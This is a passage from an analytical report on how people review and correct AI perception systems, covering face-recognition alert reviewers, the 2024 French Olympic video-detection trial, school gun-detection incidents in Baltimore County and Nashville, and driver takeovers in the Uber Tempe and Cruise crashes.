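Suppose three reviewers each receive 100 alerts, 80 correct and 20 wrong. Two of them are equally good at comparing faces, but one of them confirms matches more readily than the other. The third is better at comparing faces than either.

| Reviewer | *d*′ | *c* | Correct alerts confirmed | Wrong alerts confirmed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.4 | 0 | 61 | 5 | 76 |
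| Quick to confirm | 1.4 | −0.7 | 74 | 10 | 84 |
| More skilled | 2.4 | −0.2 | 74 | 3 | 91 |

The reviewer who is quick to confirm is right more often than the neutral one but lets through twice as many wrong alerts. This is possible because most alerts are correct. At the Metropolitan Police's recent rate of about one wrong alert in 200, someone who confirmed every alert without looking would be right 99.5% of the time and would never catch an error. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether the review works. A police force needs to know what share of the wrong alerts its reviewers reject.

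Telling the second reviewer to be more careful might make them perform like the first, who confirms five fewer wrong alerts but also dismisses 13 more correct ones. To get the third reviewer's results, the force would have to raise *d*′ by using better pictures, training reviewers effectively or choosing people who are good at the task.

### When people ignore good advice

Reviewers can also make mistakes by trusting the software too little. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 78 pairs of faces to 129 American adults online. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

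Participants got 65.3% of their first answers right and 78.9% of their final ones. The system's advice led them to correct 1,513 wrong answers and abandon 138 right ones. They would have scored 92.3% if they had always followed its advice, but when a participant was wrong and the system was right, the participant accepted the correction only about half the time.

Overconfidence explains much of this. Participants who first answered "definitely" were right 73.9% of the time, well below the system's 92.3%, but they switched to its answer in only 6.7% of those trials. Those who had guessed switched about 30% of the time. They switched about as often when the system was wrong as when it was right, which suggests that their doubts did little to help them spot its errors.

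*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, sets a demanding standard called synergy, in which a person and a system together do better than either does alone. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment scored higher with the system's help than they did alone, but not higher than the system. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell after they saw its verdict.

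The setting was artificial in ways that probably lowered participants' scores. They could not look at the faces again after seeing the software's answer, as most reviewers can. The researchers also had to invent the system's errors, because the real network classified every pair correctly. They reversed its answer on six pairs, most close to the network's threshold, and six errors are too few to study in any detail how people handle them.

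### Trained examiners and super-recognisers

Some people are much better at comparing faces than passport staff or online volunteers. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) reports how several groups did on a difficult test. Forensic examiners, who compare faces for investigations and court cases, did better than students and fingerprint examiners. So did super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, and reviewers with training in comparing faces. According to ID Tech Wire, the 184 participants included 87 trained face specialists and 13 super-recognisers. Scores varied widely from person to person.

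Examiners and super-recognisers reach similar accuracy in different ways. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared 37 super-recognisers with 16 examiners and 19 forensic laboratories on a very hard professional test. The super-recognisers made quick, confident decisions and were biased towards answering "same person", while the examiners were slow and careful and showed no bias either way. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) likewise found that super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers, while examiners used the whole response scale and agreed with one another more.

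An officer beside a camera van has to work as fast as a super-recogniser, but a tendency to answer "same person" is a bad habit for someone whose job is to stop false alerts. The evidence on whether super-recognisers have this tendency is mixed. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work in which super-recognisers required more evidence than other people when the faces were hard to match.

### Combining one person with one algorithm

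Phillips and colleagues also tested four algorithms and combined their scores with people's ratings. The American standards institute NIST, which took part in the study, says in a summary that the best algorithm was competitive with the best humans, and that combining it with one examiner gave the best result. That combination also beat two examiners together.

Hua and colleagues' study combined judgements differently, which may explain why its result appears to contradict this one. In the 2018 study, the person and the algorithm judged the faces separately, and the researchers then combined their ratings statistically. In the 2025 study, the person saw the algorithm's answer and then made the final decision.

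A simple model shows why combining separate judgements can work. Assume that the person and the software make independent errors, that neither leans towards "same" or "different", and that their scores are on the same scale. Averaging the two scores then gives:

z(accuracy of the pair) = [z(person's accuracy) + z(software's accuracy)] ÷ √2

| Person alone | Software alone | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|
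| 65.3% | 92.3% | 90.1% |
| 80% | 92.3% | 94.5% |
| 92.3% | 92.3% | 97.8% |

The first row uses the unaided accuracy of Hua and colleagues' participants. Averaging their judgments with the software's would have been slightly less accurate than the software alone, but far more accurate than the 78.9% they reached when they had the final say. In this model, a person improves on software of this quality only if they score above about 72% alone. NIST's summary also describes a range in which the algorithm does better without the human.

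The real gain is likely to be smaller than in the table. Howard and colleagues point out that people and algorithms may be misled by the same facial features, which would mean their errors are not independent. An officer who receives a live alert also already knows that the software has found a match. To get a separate judgement, a force would have to show its reviewers some pairs that the software had not matched, without telling them which pairs those were.

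### How close the experiments come to the street

Officers on the street have a few seconds to judge an alert, as did the participants in Hua and colleagues' study. Their false alerts involve lookalikes chosen by software, as the passport lists did. Ordinary staff did no better than students in the passport studies, so the use of untrained volunteers matters less than one might expect.

The biggest difference between these experiments and street use is how often the software is wrong. Most of the experiments used equal numbers of matching and non-matching faces, whereas nearly all of London's alerts are correct. People miss rare targets more often, so they would probably catch a smaller share of false alerts on the street. Software may help with this. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that a face recognition aid helped people find rare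 non-matching pairs, though it could also bias them.

None of these face-matching studies had participants listen to a radio, watch a moving crowd or do a second task. A control room has all the conditions for complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, and its camera images are often worse than passport photographs. Officers on the street have one big advantage over the volunteers because they can talk to the person, as the Met's officers did after most of its false alerts in 2024–25.

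The results shouldn't be applied to other kinds of alert. Most people can tell a suitcase from a bin bag in a clear picture, whatever label the software gives it. When reviewers misjudge an alert about an unattended bag, it is more likely because they didn't look at the picture or because the owner was standing just outside it.

### Does more time help?

Longer viewing improves accuracy a little. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, final accuracy rose from 77.6% with two seconds of viewing to 79.8% with ten. Participants switched from correct answers to the system's wrong ones somewhat less often with ten seconds, but that difference could be due to chance. In an untimed version of the passport-list test, 36 students judged only 45.1% of the lists for adult applicants correctly, and 39.0% of those for children, whose faces change faster. Extra time seems to help skilled viewers most. White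 and colleagues' 2015 paper cites research in which examiners' advantage over students was clearest with longer viewing times.

Police usually have far more time when they search stored images after a crime. A detective submits a picture, often from a security camera, and the software ranks the most similar faces in a database. In Italy, the police system SARI searches more than 10 million images. It always returns 50 candidates, even if the suspect is not in the database, and the operator must decide whether any of them is the right person.

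*Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* defines the false positive identification rate as the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return at least one candidate within the threshold. A system that always returns 50 faces, whatever their scores, has a rate of 100%, so the reviewer has to reject every wrong match.

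A threshold would remove many of these candidates, but in a database of that size some strangers would still pass it. NPL measured one false match per 60 million comparisons for London's live system at a threshold of 0.60. At that rate, a search of 10 million images for someone who isn't among them would produce a false match about 15% of the time. The rate may well be worse for blurred pictures from a shop camera.

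Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, modelled an experiment on the Italian system. The 180 untrained participants studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list of 50 candidates. They had up to three and a half minutes per list and could open any candidate beside the original face as often as they liked. Half of the lists did not contain the person.

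Participants wrongly picked someone from 28% of the lists without the target when the screen showed a group of faces in a grid, and from 40% when it showed one face at a time. Displaying the software's similarity percentages had no clear overall effect on accuracy. With one face at a time, participants made wrong picks from 24% of these lists without the percentages, 44% with them, and 52% when the researchers displayed them but told participants to ignore them. Each of these three figures comes from only 20 people, and the pattern was not statistically significant, so it would need to be tested in a larger experiment.

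Participants who made more side-by-side comparisons did slightly worse. The comparisons may not have caused the errors, since people who find the task hard probably check more often. But the result suggests that looking repeatedly won't make up for an inability to tell the faces apart.

### Innocent people on the list

Searches of stored images have led American police to arrest innocent people, even though nobody had to decide within seconds. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft of watches more than a year earlier. A search had linked a poor image from the shop's camera to his old driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked Williams out of a set of photographs.

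In 2024, police arrested a Fort Myers man for a crime in Jacksonville Beach, at the other end of Florida, after a search by the Jacksonville sheriff's office returned a 93% match. Prosecutors later dropped the case. A 93% similarity score does not mean the match has a 93% chance of being right, and a database of millions may contain several people who would score about as high.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition in a bank fraud investigation. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time, and prosecutors dismissed the charges.

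These cases show why an extra visual check may add little. The software has already searched a huge number of faces for the one that looks most like the suspect. If it finds an innocent lookalike, the detective who compares the pictures will see a strong resemblance, and so will a witness who looks at a photo line-up. Both are reacting to the same resemblance the software found, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the match. We can't tell from these cases how often such searches end in a wrongful arrest, because police forces do not routinely count the searches or follow up the errors.

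Extra time helps more if investigators spend it on evidence unrelated to the face, such as phone locations, work shifts or payments. The bank records that cleared Lipps covered the weeks of the fraud, so they already existed when police arrested her.

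## What did trials of automatic detection find in stations, streets and schools?

Automatic detection is harder to test off-site than face matching. Nobody can predict how many bags people will leave behind in a station, or what the software will mistake for an abandoned bag, so the best evidence comes from cameras in use. The most fully documented trial took place in France around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games.

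### The French Olympic trial

The railway operator SNCF has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains and only a few dozen people to watch them, according to the Comité d'évaluation. A law of May 2023 allowed French police and transport operators to run detection software on security cameras at large sporting, recreational and cultural events until 31 March 2025. It banned facial recognition and allowed the software only to signal an event. A decree listed eight kinds of event:

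- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- intrusion into a forbidden area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- fires

Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. SNCF and RATP each analysed up to 300 cameras at once, while Cannes used 17. Wintics supplied the software in and around Paris, and Videtics supplied it in Cannes. *Rapport d'information*, a French Senate report (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), put the total cost at about €0.9 million.

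The software did not learn from the trial footage. Any improvement in results came from people moving a camera, redrawing a zone or changing a limit.

At first, SNCF spent nearly two weeks on this work for events that lasted one to three days. Perspective was a recurring problem. A camera image is flat, so the head and shoulders of someone standing on a platform can overlap the track behind them, and the software then reports a person on the track. Installers can draw a smaller zone to prevent this, but they still want an alert when someone sits on the platform edge, and that person also appears partly on the track.

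The installers configured the software in fine weather, but the Olympics began in heavy rain. This distribution shift caused false alerts for puddles, and operators had to switch off some cameras temporarily. At the Gare du Nord in Paris, the software also reacted to furniture that the station had added for the Games.

### Good at intruders, bad at luggage

The operators counted errors in their own ways, so small differences between them mean little. The difference between kinds of event is too large to come from counting methods. These are the main figures that the Comité d'évaluation collected:

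| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 168 | 62% |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| SNCF, six events | Intrusion | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 41 | 12% |
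| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 | 10% |

Station furniture caused 94 of SNCF's 168 false alerts for abandoned objects, and reflections, puddles or light caused 35. The software sometimes reported people who were sitting or standing still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects.

The difference between the two tasks probably explains much of the gap. To identify an intrusion, the software has to detect a person inside a zone, whereas to identify an abandoned bag it has to detect the bag and also establish that nobody is with it. It raised false alerts when it failed to detect owners who were sitting down, had their legs hidden behind their luggage, or wore clothes close in colour to the floor.

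Many of the correct alerts for objects were useless too. SNCF counted 102 of the 270 alerts as correct, a precision of 38%, but 81 of the correct ones were for cleaning equipment, such as buckets and brooms. Only 21 alerts, or 8% of the total, were worth checking.

SNCF's precision for crowd density during the Olympics was 100%, but this was based on only five alerts and is compatible with a true precision as low as 55%. The committee also reports that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 Olympic alerts were correct. Objects accounted for 102 of the correct alerts and density for five, so at least 685 would have to be for intrusion, yet SNCF counted only 660 correct intrusion alerts across all six events. One of the totals must be wrong, or SNCF changed its definition of a correct alert.

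Some functions hardly worked. The Paris police gave up on detecting falls during the set-up phase because the software confused people with any object of a similar size, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. Fire detectors reacted to flashing lights on vehicles, illuminated signs and sunlight on fountains. All these results are from 2024, and newer models should make fewer of these mistakes, which a person would almost never make.

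### From a correct alert to a patrol

Very few alerts led anyone to go and look. RATP's software raised 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, and reviewers in a separate room passed 14 to the security control centre. The Paris police recorded one intervention on the ground in the whole trial, and SNCF recorded seven, mostly for intrusions. The police classed 55 of their Paralympic alerts as useful because the command room took some action, so most of those actions must have stopped short of an intervention.

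The Games were a poor setting for judging the software's usefulness because so many police officers, security staff and volunteers were on site that somebody had often already noticed the problem. The Comité d'évaluation saw one camera pointed at a side entrance where police officers were already checking everyone who came in. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue east of Paris, where it monitored an uninhabited island with no permanent patrol. It still raised many false alerts for insects, animals and branches in the wind, but the police could check with a drone before sending anyone on a bicycle.

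SNCF used the software only in stations where staff could respond in time. Even a correct alert about someone crossing the tracks achieves nothing if the nearest guard is several minutes away. In one successful case, a reviewer received an alert about a person in a closed railway tunnel, saw the person on the live picture and sent a security team. The official record of the offence named the reviewer but did not mention the software, on the grounds that a human had made the observation. Such records therefore cannot be used to count how often the software contributed to a fine.

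### One alert every 30 seconds

At the Cannes film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras raised 37,194 alerts in 13 days, more than the reviewers could handle. One municipal police officer per shift received about 119 alerts an hour, day and night. The officers dealt with 25,639, or one every 44 seconds on average, and never reached the other 11,555. None of the alerts they handled required anyone to go to the scene.

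The town then raised the alert threshold, chose lower cameras and adjusted the settings with the supplier. By the Christmas market, officers could do other work between alerts. They and their managers described the change as decisive. False alerts were still common, but staff told the Comité d'évaluation that the results made more sense to them.

SNCF's reviewers had far less to check. The system raised 1,552 alerts over 56 days, or about one every 42 minutes of staffed time, and SNCF needed no extra reviewers. A reviewer could check every alert properly but had long waits between alerts, as in the earlier example of an improved detector.

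Operators elsewhere in the trial also chose settings that would limit their staff's workload. Thresholds for crowd density were often high, and Cannes got no density alerts during the festival. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it got no movement alerts during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert. These settings made the results impossible to interpret, because an operator with no alerts can't tell whether the crowds were calm or the threshold was too high.

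Reviewers also could not pause alerts themselves. If maintenance workers spent an hour in a forbidden area, the software could report them repeatedly, and only an administrator could suspend the analysis on that camera. A pause button for reviewers would have removed many of these alerts without changing the threshold for everything else.

### Should the screen mark what triggered the alert?

The alerts in the trial did not mark what had triggered them, although installers could see the software's outlines during setup. RATP wanted a marker, while SNCF feared one would influence its staff. The Cannes police stressed that officers should search the scene actively. The Comité d'évaluation thought a marker could have made checking simpler and helped staff understand why false alerts occurred.

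The face-matching experiments give some support to SNCF's concern, because a label changed how readily people called two strangers a match. But the typical error in a station was a bench or a puddle reported as luggage. A box around the bench would let the reviewer dismiss the alert at a glance. Without it, they have to search a crowded concourse for a bag that doesn't exist, and may pick out someone's real bag instead. The case for leaving out the box is stronger when the object is ambiguous, such as a small dark shape in someone's hand. Nobody in the French trial compared the two displays, so the disagreement remains a matter of judgement. A screen could also show the plain picture first and add the box after a few seconds.

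### The events nobody counted

The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for operators to check a sample of the video for events the software had missed, but only some did, and only occasionally.

SNCF compared the software's alerts with incidents that staff had reported to the control centre. It found no reported incident that the software should have detected on the cameras and at the times in question. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison could reveal only misses that staff had noticed and reported. It also found a different kind of gap. On 30 July 2024, problems at the Gare de Lyon in Paris might have been expected to cause overcrowding, but none of the cameras set up to measure density had any overcrowding in view.

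At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols that had entered the monitored zone. Committee members asked whether it had missed any others. The police had not checked, but when they did, they found that only two patrols had entered. The committee would also have liked staff to test the software by leaving bags, walking into closed areas and simulating fires. Later evaluations could easily include such tests.

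Senators Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the technology permanently or abandoning it, and recommended a longer trial with better evaluation. All four users wanted to continue. Parliament voted for an extension in a transport security law in spring 2025, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension that April because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then included an extension to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

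### A year at Willesden Green

London had already tested software that detected a broader list of events, including fare evasion, people on the tracks, weapons and aggressive behaviour. Transport for London ran it on the cameras at Willesden Green, an Underground station in the north-west of the city, from October 2022 to September 2023. According to documents Transport for London released to the magazine Wired, the software raised more than 44,000 alerts and sent 19,000 of them to station staff in real time.

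That is about 52 live alerts a day at one station, nearly twice as many as SNCF's reviewers received from up to 300 cameras. Station staff also have passengers to help and may not be near a screen. Wired's documents describe errors that came as much from how the event was defined as from the image. The software flagged children following their parents through the ticket gates as possible fare evaders, and it could not tell a folding bicycle, which passengers may bring on the train, from an ordinary one. The total number of alerts doesn't show how many were correct or how many changed what staff did.

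### Looking for guns

Guns are harder to detect than luggage. A gun may be only a few pixels wide in the image, a hand covers part of it, and most people who carry one illegally keep it out of sight. Wintics did not offer gun detection in the French trial because it considered its software not good enough, and only Cannes tested the function.

During the festival, the software there raised false alerts for people who stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and missed some guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. With lower cameras and better settings, it later detected soldiers' rifles and children's toy pistols, according to the Comité d'évaluation, though it still confused bag straps and pushchairs with weapons. The only alert that led officers to investigate came at the Christmas market, where the software correctly detected a weapon-shaped object, a blunt katana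 that somebody had won at a funfair stall.

American schools use such software on a much larger scale. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, analyses pictures from a school's existing cameras. If an object scores above a threshold, the company's staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that more than 600 schools in 50 districts have used the system. One of these districts, Baltimore County in Maryland, had connected all 165 of its schools by spring 2024.

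Maryland's Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, examined two years of alerts there, up to November 2025. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At those rates, of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the school district and fewer than four would lead to a police call.

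A lawsuit against the company cites these figures as proof that over 99% of alerts were false. Matthews points out that they don't prove this, because some alerts were for replica guns or other objects that deserved a second look. The figures do show how many alerts the two human checks filtered out. They don't show whether Omnilert's staff ever dismissed a real gun among the 96%, which would be a more serious mistake than a false alert.

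### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
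| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for a possible gun |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The school's principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

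Allen said officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only the crisp packet. In *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, Tsui and Sottile quote him as wondering whether he was about to die.

People had checked the image twice before the principal acted. Omnilert's reviewers checked it first and mistook the object for a gun. A spokesperson told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the image closely resembled a gun and that most people would still think so even knowing what it was. Allen, who was shown the picture by police, said it looked like a bag of chips. The three officials who made the second check correctly decided within two minutes that it was not a gun. That was 11 minutes before the principal reported the alert and 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

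Their decision to cancel the alert went out as a text message. The principal had opened the original alert on a phone, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. According to The Banner, the inspector general found that someone doing this could miss the cancellation. The principal reported noticing the message only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking with police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

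Each step also removed some of the doubt. According to the students' lawsuit, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert's staff forwarded an image that seemed to them to show one, and the suit alleges that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot. The report that reached the officers on patrol described a suspicious person with a weapon. A screenshot still shows a possible gun after the alert has been cancelled. A dispatcher who hears "suspicious person with a weapon" has no reason to look up the status of a camera alert.

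The police already had the information they needed. Ten of the 15 people who received the Kenwood alert worked for the county police, and the police representative had helped cancel it. But there was apparently no link between that cancellation and the precinct that sent the officers.

### Getting a cancellation to the right people

The school district said that principals receive alerts only for awareness and should speak to its central safety office if they are worried. It retrained its administrators in November 2025. The inspector general could not confirm that earlier training had taken place, because there were no attendance records. Training would help with a principal who didn't know the rule. It would help less with one who has a picture of a possible gun on their phone and can't reach the safety office, because most people would then call the police.

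The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that the district reconsider how many people receive them. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Banner that the district had had no false positives. He presumably meant none that led to a police response, since he also described cases in which students turned out to have toy weapons. Under that arrangement, the Kenwood principal would not have received an alert to forward. The drawback is that the response depends on a few people being available, including at seven in the evening.

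*Omnilert*, a web page on the case by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone. It also recommends telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. Checking alerts at dispatch seems the most useful of the proposals, because it would work even if a principal overlooked the cancellation and forwarded a screenshot. The principal or school officer would still have to tell the dispatcher that the call is about a camera alert.

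Omnilert told reporters that it regretted the incident but that the process had "functioned as intended", with rapid human verification. That is a fair description of the first two minutes, but it omits the notification design, which the inspector general identified as a possible cause of the mistake. Allen and three of the friends who were with him sued the company, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a court order suspending use of the system until the county has better procedures.

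The inspector general also addressed a complaint that the software singled out students of colour, and found no bias because it detects objects and doesn't take race or gender into account. This reasoning is weak, because the face-matching software that British police used wasn't given anyone's race either, and its error rates still differed greatly between groups. A phone or a crisp packet might be harder to tell from a gun against dark skin or in poor light. To find out whether this happens, the county would have to compare false alerts across groups of students, and it has thousands of forwarded alerts to use. Allen's grandfather raised the separate question of whether the principal would have called the police about a white student, which no test of the software can answer.

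### No alert at Antioch High School

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, the same company's system missed a real gun. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire with a pistol in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed Josselin Corea Escalante, who was 16, wounded another student and then shot himself. The district had used Omnilert in all its schools since February 2024. Because the system did not detect the pistol, it sent no image to Omnilert's reviewers, who might have recognised the gun immediately.

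The district and Omnilert explain the miss differently. A district spokesperson said the shooter was too far from the cameras (Axios, *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School*, 2025). CNN quoted Omnilert's chief executive as saying the gun was not visible. After a wounded student sued, the company told WPLN News that the software had not malfunctioned and "simply was not present in the area of the shooting", because the district had chosen which cameras to connect. It added that the system did raise an alert for police officers at the school.

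These explanations call for different remedies. If distance was the problem, the district needed closer or sharper cameras. If the district had not connected a camera that covered the cafeteria, it could have done so, much as SNCF could have chosen other cameras at the Gare de Lyon. If the pistol stayed hidden until the first shot, no camera would have given a warning. In any of these cases, the software could have worked as designed while the school had less protection than its staff and parents assumed.

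The student's lawsuit, filed on 1 May 2026 against Omnilert and the firm that installed the system, centers on that assumption. It alleges that the company did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and whether the weapon is in view. No court has ruled on the claim, and the Baltimore County figures can't confirm or refute it because they count only what the software flagged. Days after the shooting, according to NewsChannel 5, the Nashville district began a trial of weapon scanners at Antioch, which had no metal detectors. Unlike cameras, scanners at the door can detect a gun hidden in a bag or under a coat.

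## Can a safety driver or remote assistant correct what a vehicle perceives?

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds, so a person who is supposed to correct its software has to notice the error, decide what to do and act within a few car lengths. A guard who gets a doubtful alert has more time and can look at the picture again before sending anyone.

How much a vehicle relies on a person depends on its level of automation, rated from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver constantly watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver but works only in certain areas or conditions. Many of the vehicles discussed here combine cameras with radar or lidar, so their errors do not always come from vision software alone.

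### How long a takeover takes

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. One analysis they cite covers 520 cases from earlier research. The average time was 2.72 seconds, but individual studies had averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how far a car travels in some of the measured times:

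| Drivers and situation | Takeover time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers | 1.14 s on average | 16 m |
| 520 cases from earlier research | 2.72 s on average | 38 m |
| Young drivers, urgent request, heavy traffic | 3.52 s on average (standard deviation 1.17 s) | 49 m |
| Older drivers who were reading, no urgency | 4.33 s on average (standard deviation 1.84 s) | 60 m |
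| Slowest driver in a study of non-urgent requests | 25.7 s | 357 m |

Stopping takes about another 14 metres with hard braking. Some drivers also take longer than average to respond. If the older readers' times followed a bell curve, about one in six would need more than 6.2 seconds, or 86 metres of travel. Real takeover times include more very slow responses than a bell curve predicts.

Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers somewhat more warning than they need improves results, but giving them far more makes results worse. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

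All these times are measured from a request, but perception errors often occur without one. When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, nothing triggers a request for help. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 6,206 takeovers on real roads, where drivers of Level 2 cars often step in without a request. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began doing so before the system switched off.

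The danger often grew briefly after the driver took control. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. A car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres in that time.

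Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car approached the vehicle ahead more aggressively than a model of human braking predicted. They seem to have reacted to how the car moved, since a driver watching the road can't see that the software has mislabelled something. The data include only takeovers, so they don't show how often drivers overlooked an error.

### Tempe: a supervisor who looked up too late

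On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The modified Volvo was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with a safety driver at the wheel. Its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates accidents but can't issue binding rules, reconstructed the software's output from the car's records:

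| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and travelling along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the lane beside the car |
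| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal for its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to follow the lane. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and in most cases predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history, it predicted that Herzberg would travel along her lane, as a car or bicycle usually would.

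A person crossing at an ordinary walking pace covers about four metres in three seconds, which is the width of a lane on that road. The sensors recorded this movement, but the software repeatedly discarded the record. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. The driver got no alert during that second. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

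A tablet beside the driver showed the route and the car's movement, but nothing warned her that the labels were changing. She could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen, but she was looking down for five of the last six seconds. Phone records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and respond. It calculated that full braking, started as late as about two seconds before impact, would have prevented the crash.

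That calculation applies to a driver who brakes on seeing a person in the road. But Uber expected its safety drivers to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. A driver following that rule has to wait to see whether the car will brake, which uses up part of the two to four seconds.

The driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This complacency gets worse as failures become rarer, as Bainbridge's argument about reliable machines would suggest. Uber put two people in each test car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The checks they did make between April 2017 and February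 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy.

Changes to the car might have helped more than a better supervisor. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid interference with Uber's radar. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes. In Uber's simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Both companies were simulating a crash whose details they already knew, and Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so the results are probably optimistic.

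### San Francisco: nobody to check before the car moved

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of the robotaxis, which also hit her. The engineering firm Exponent investigated for Cruise and found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

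The software then misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, and its programmed response was to pull over. The car drove about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car had failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, where it had no need to pull over.

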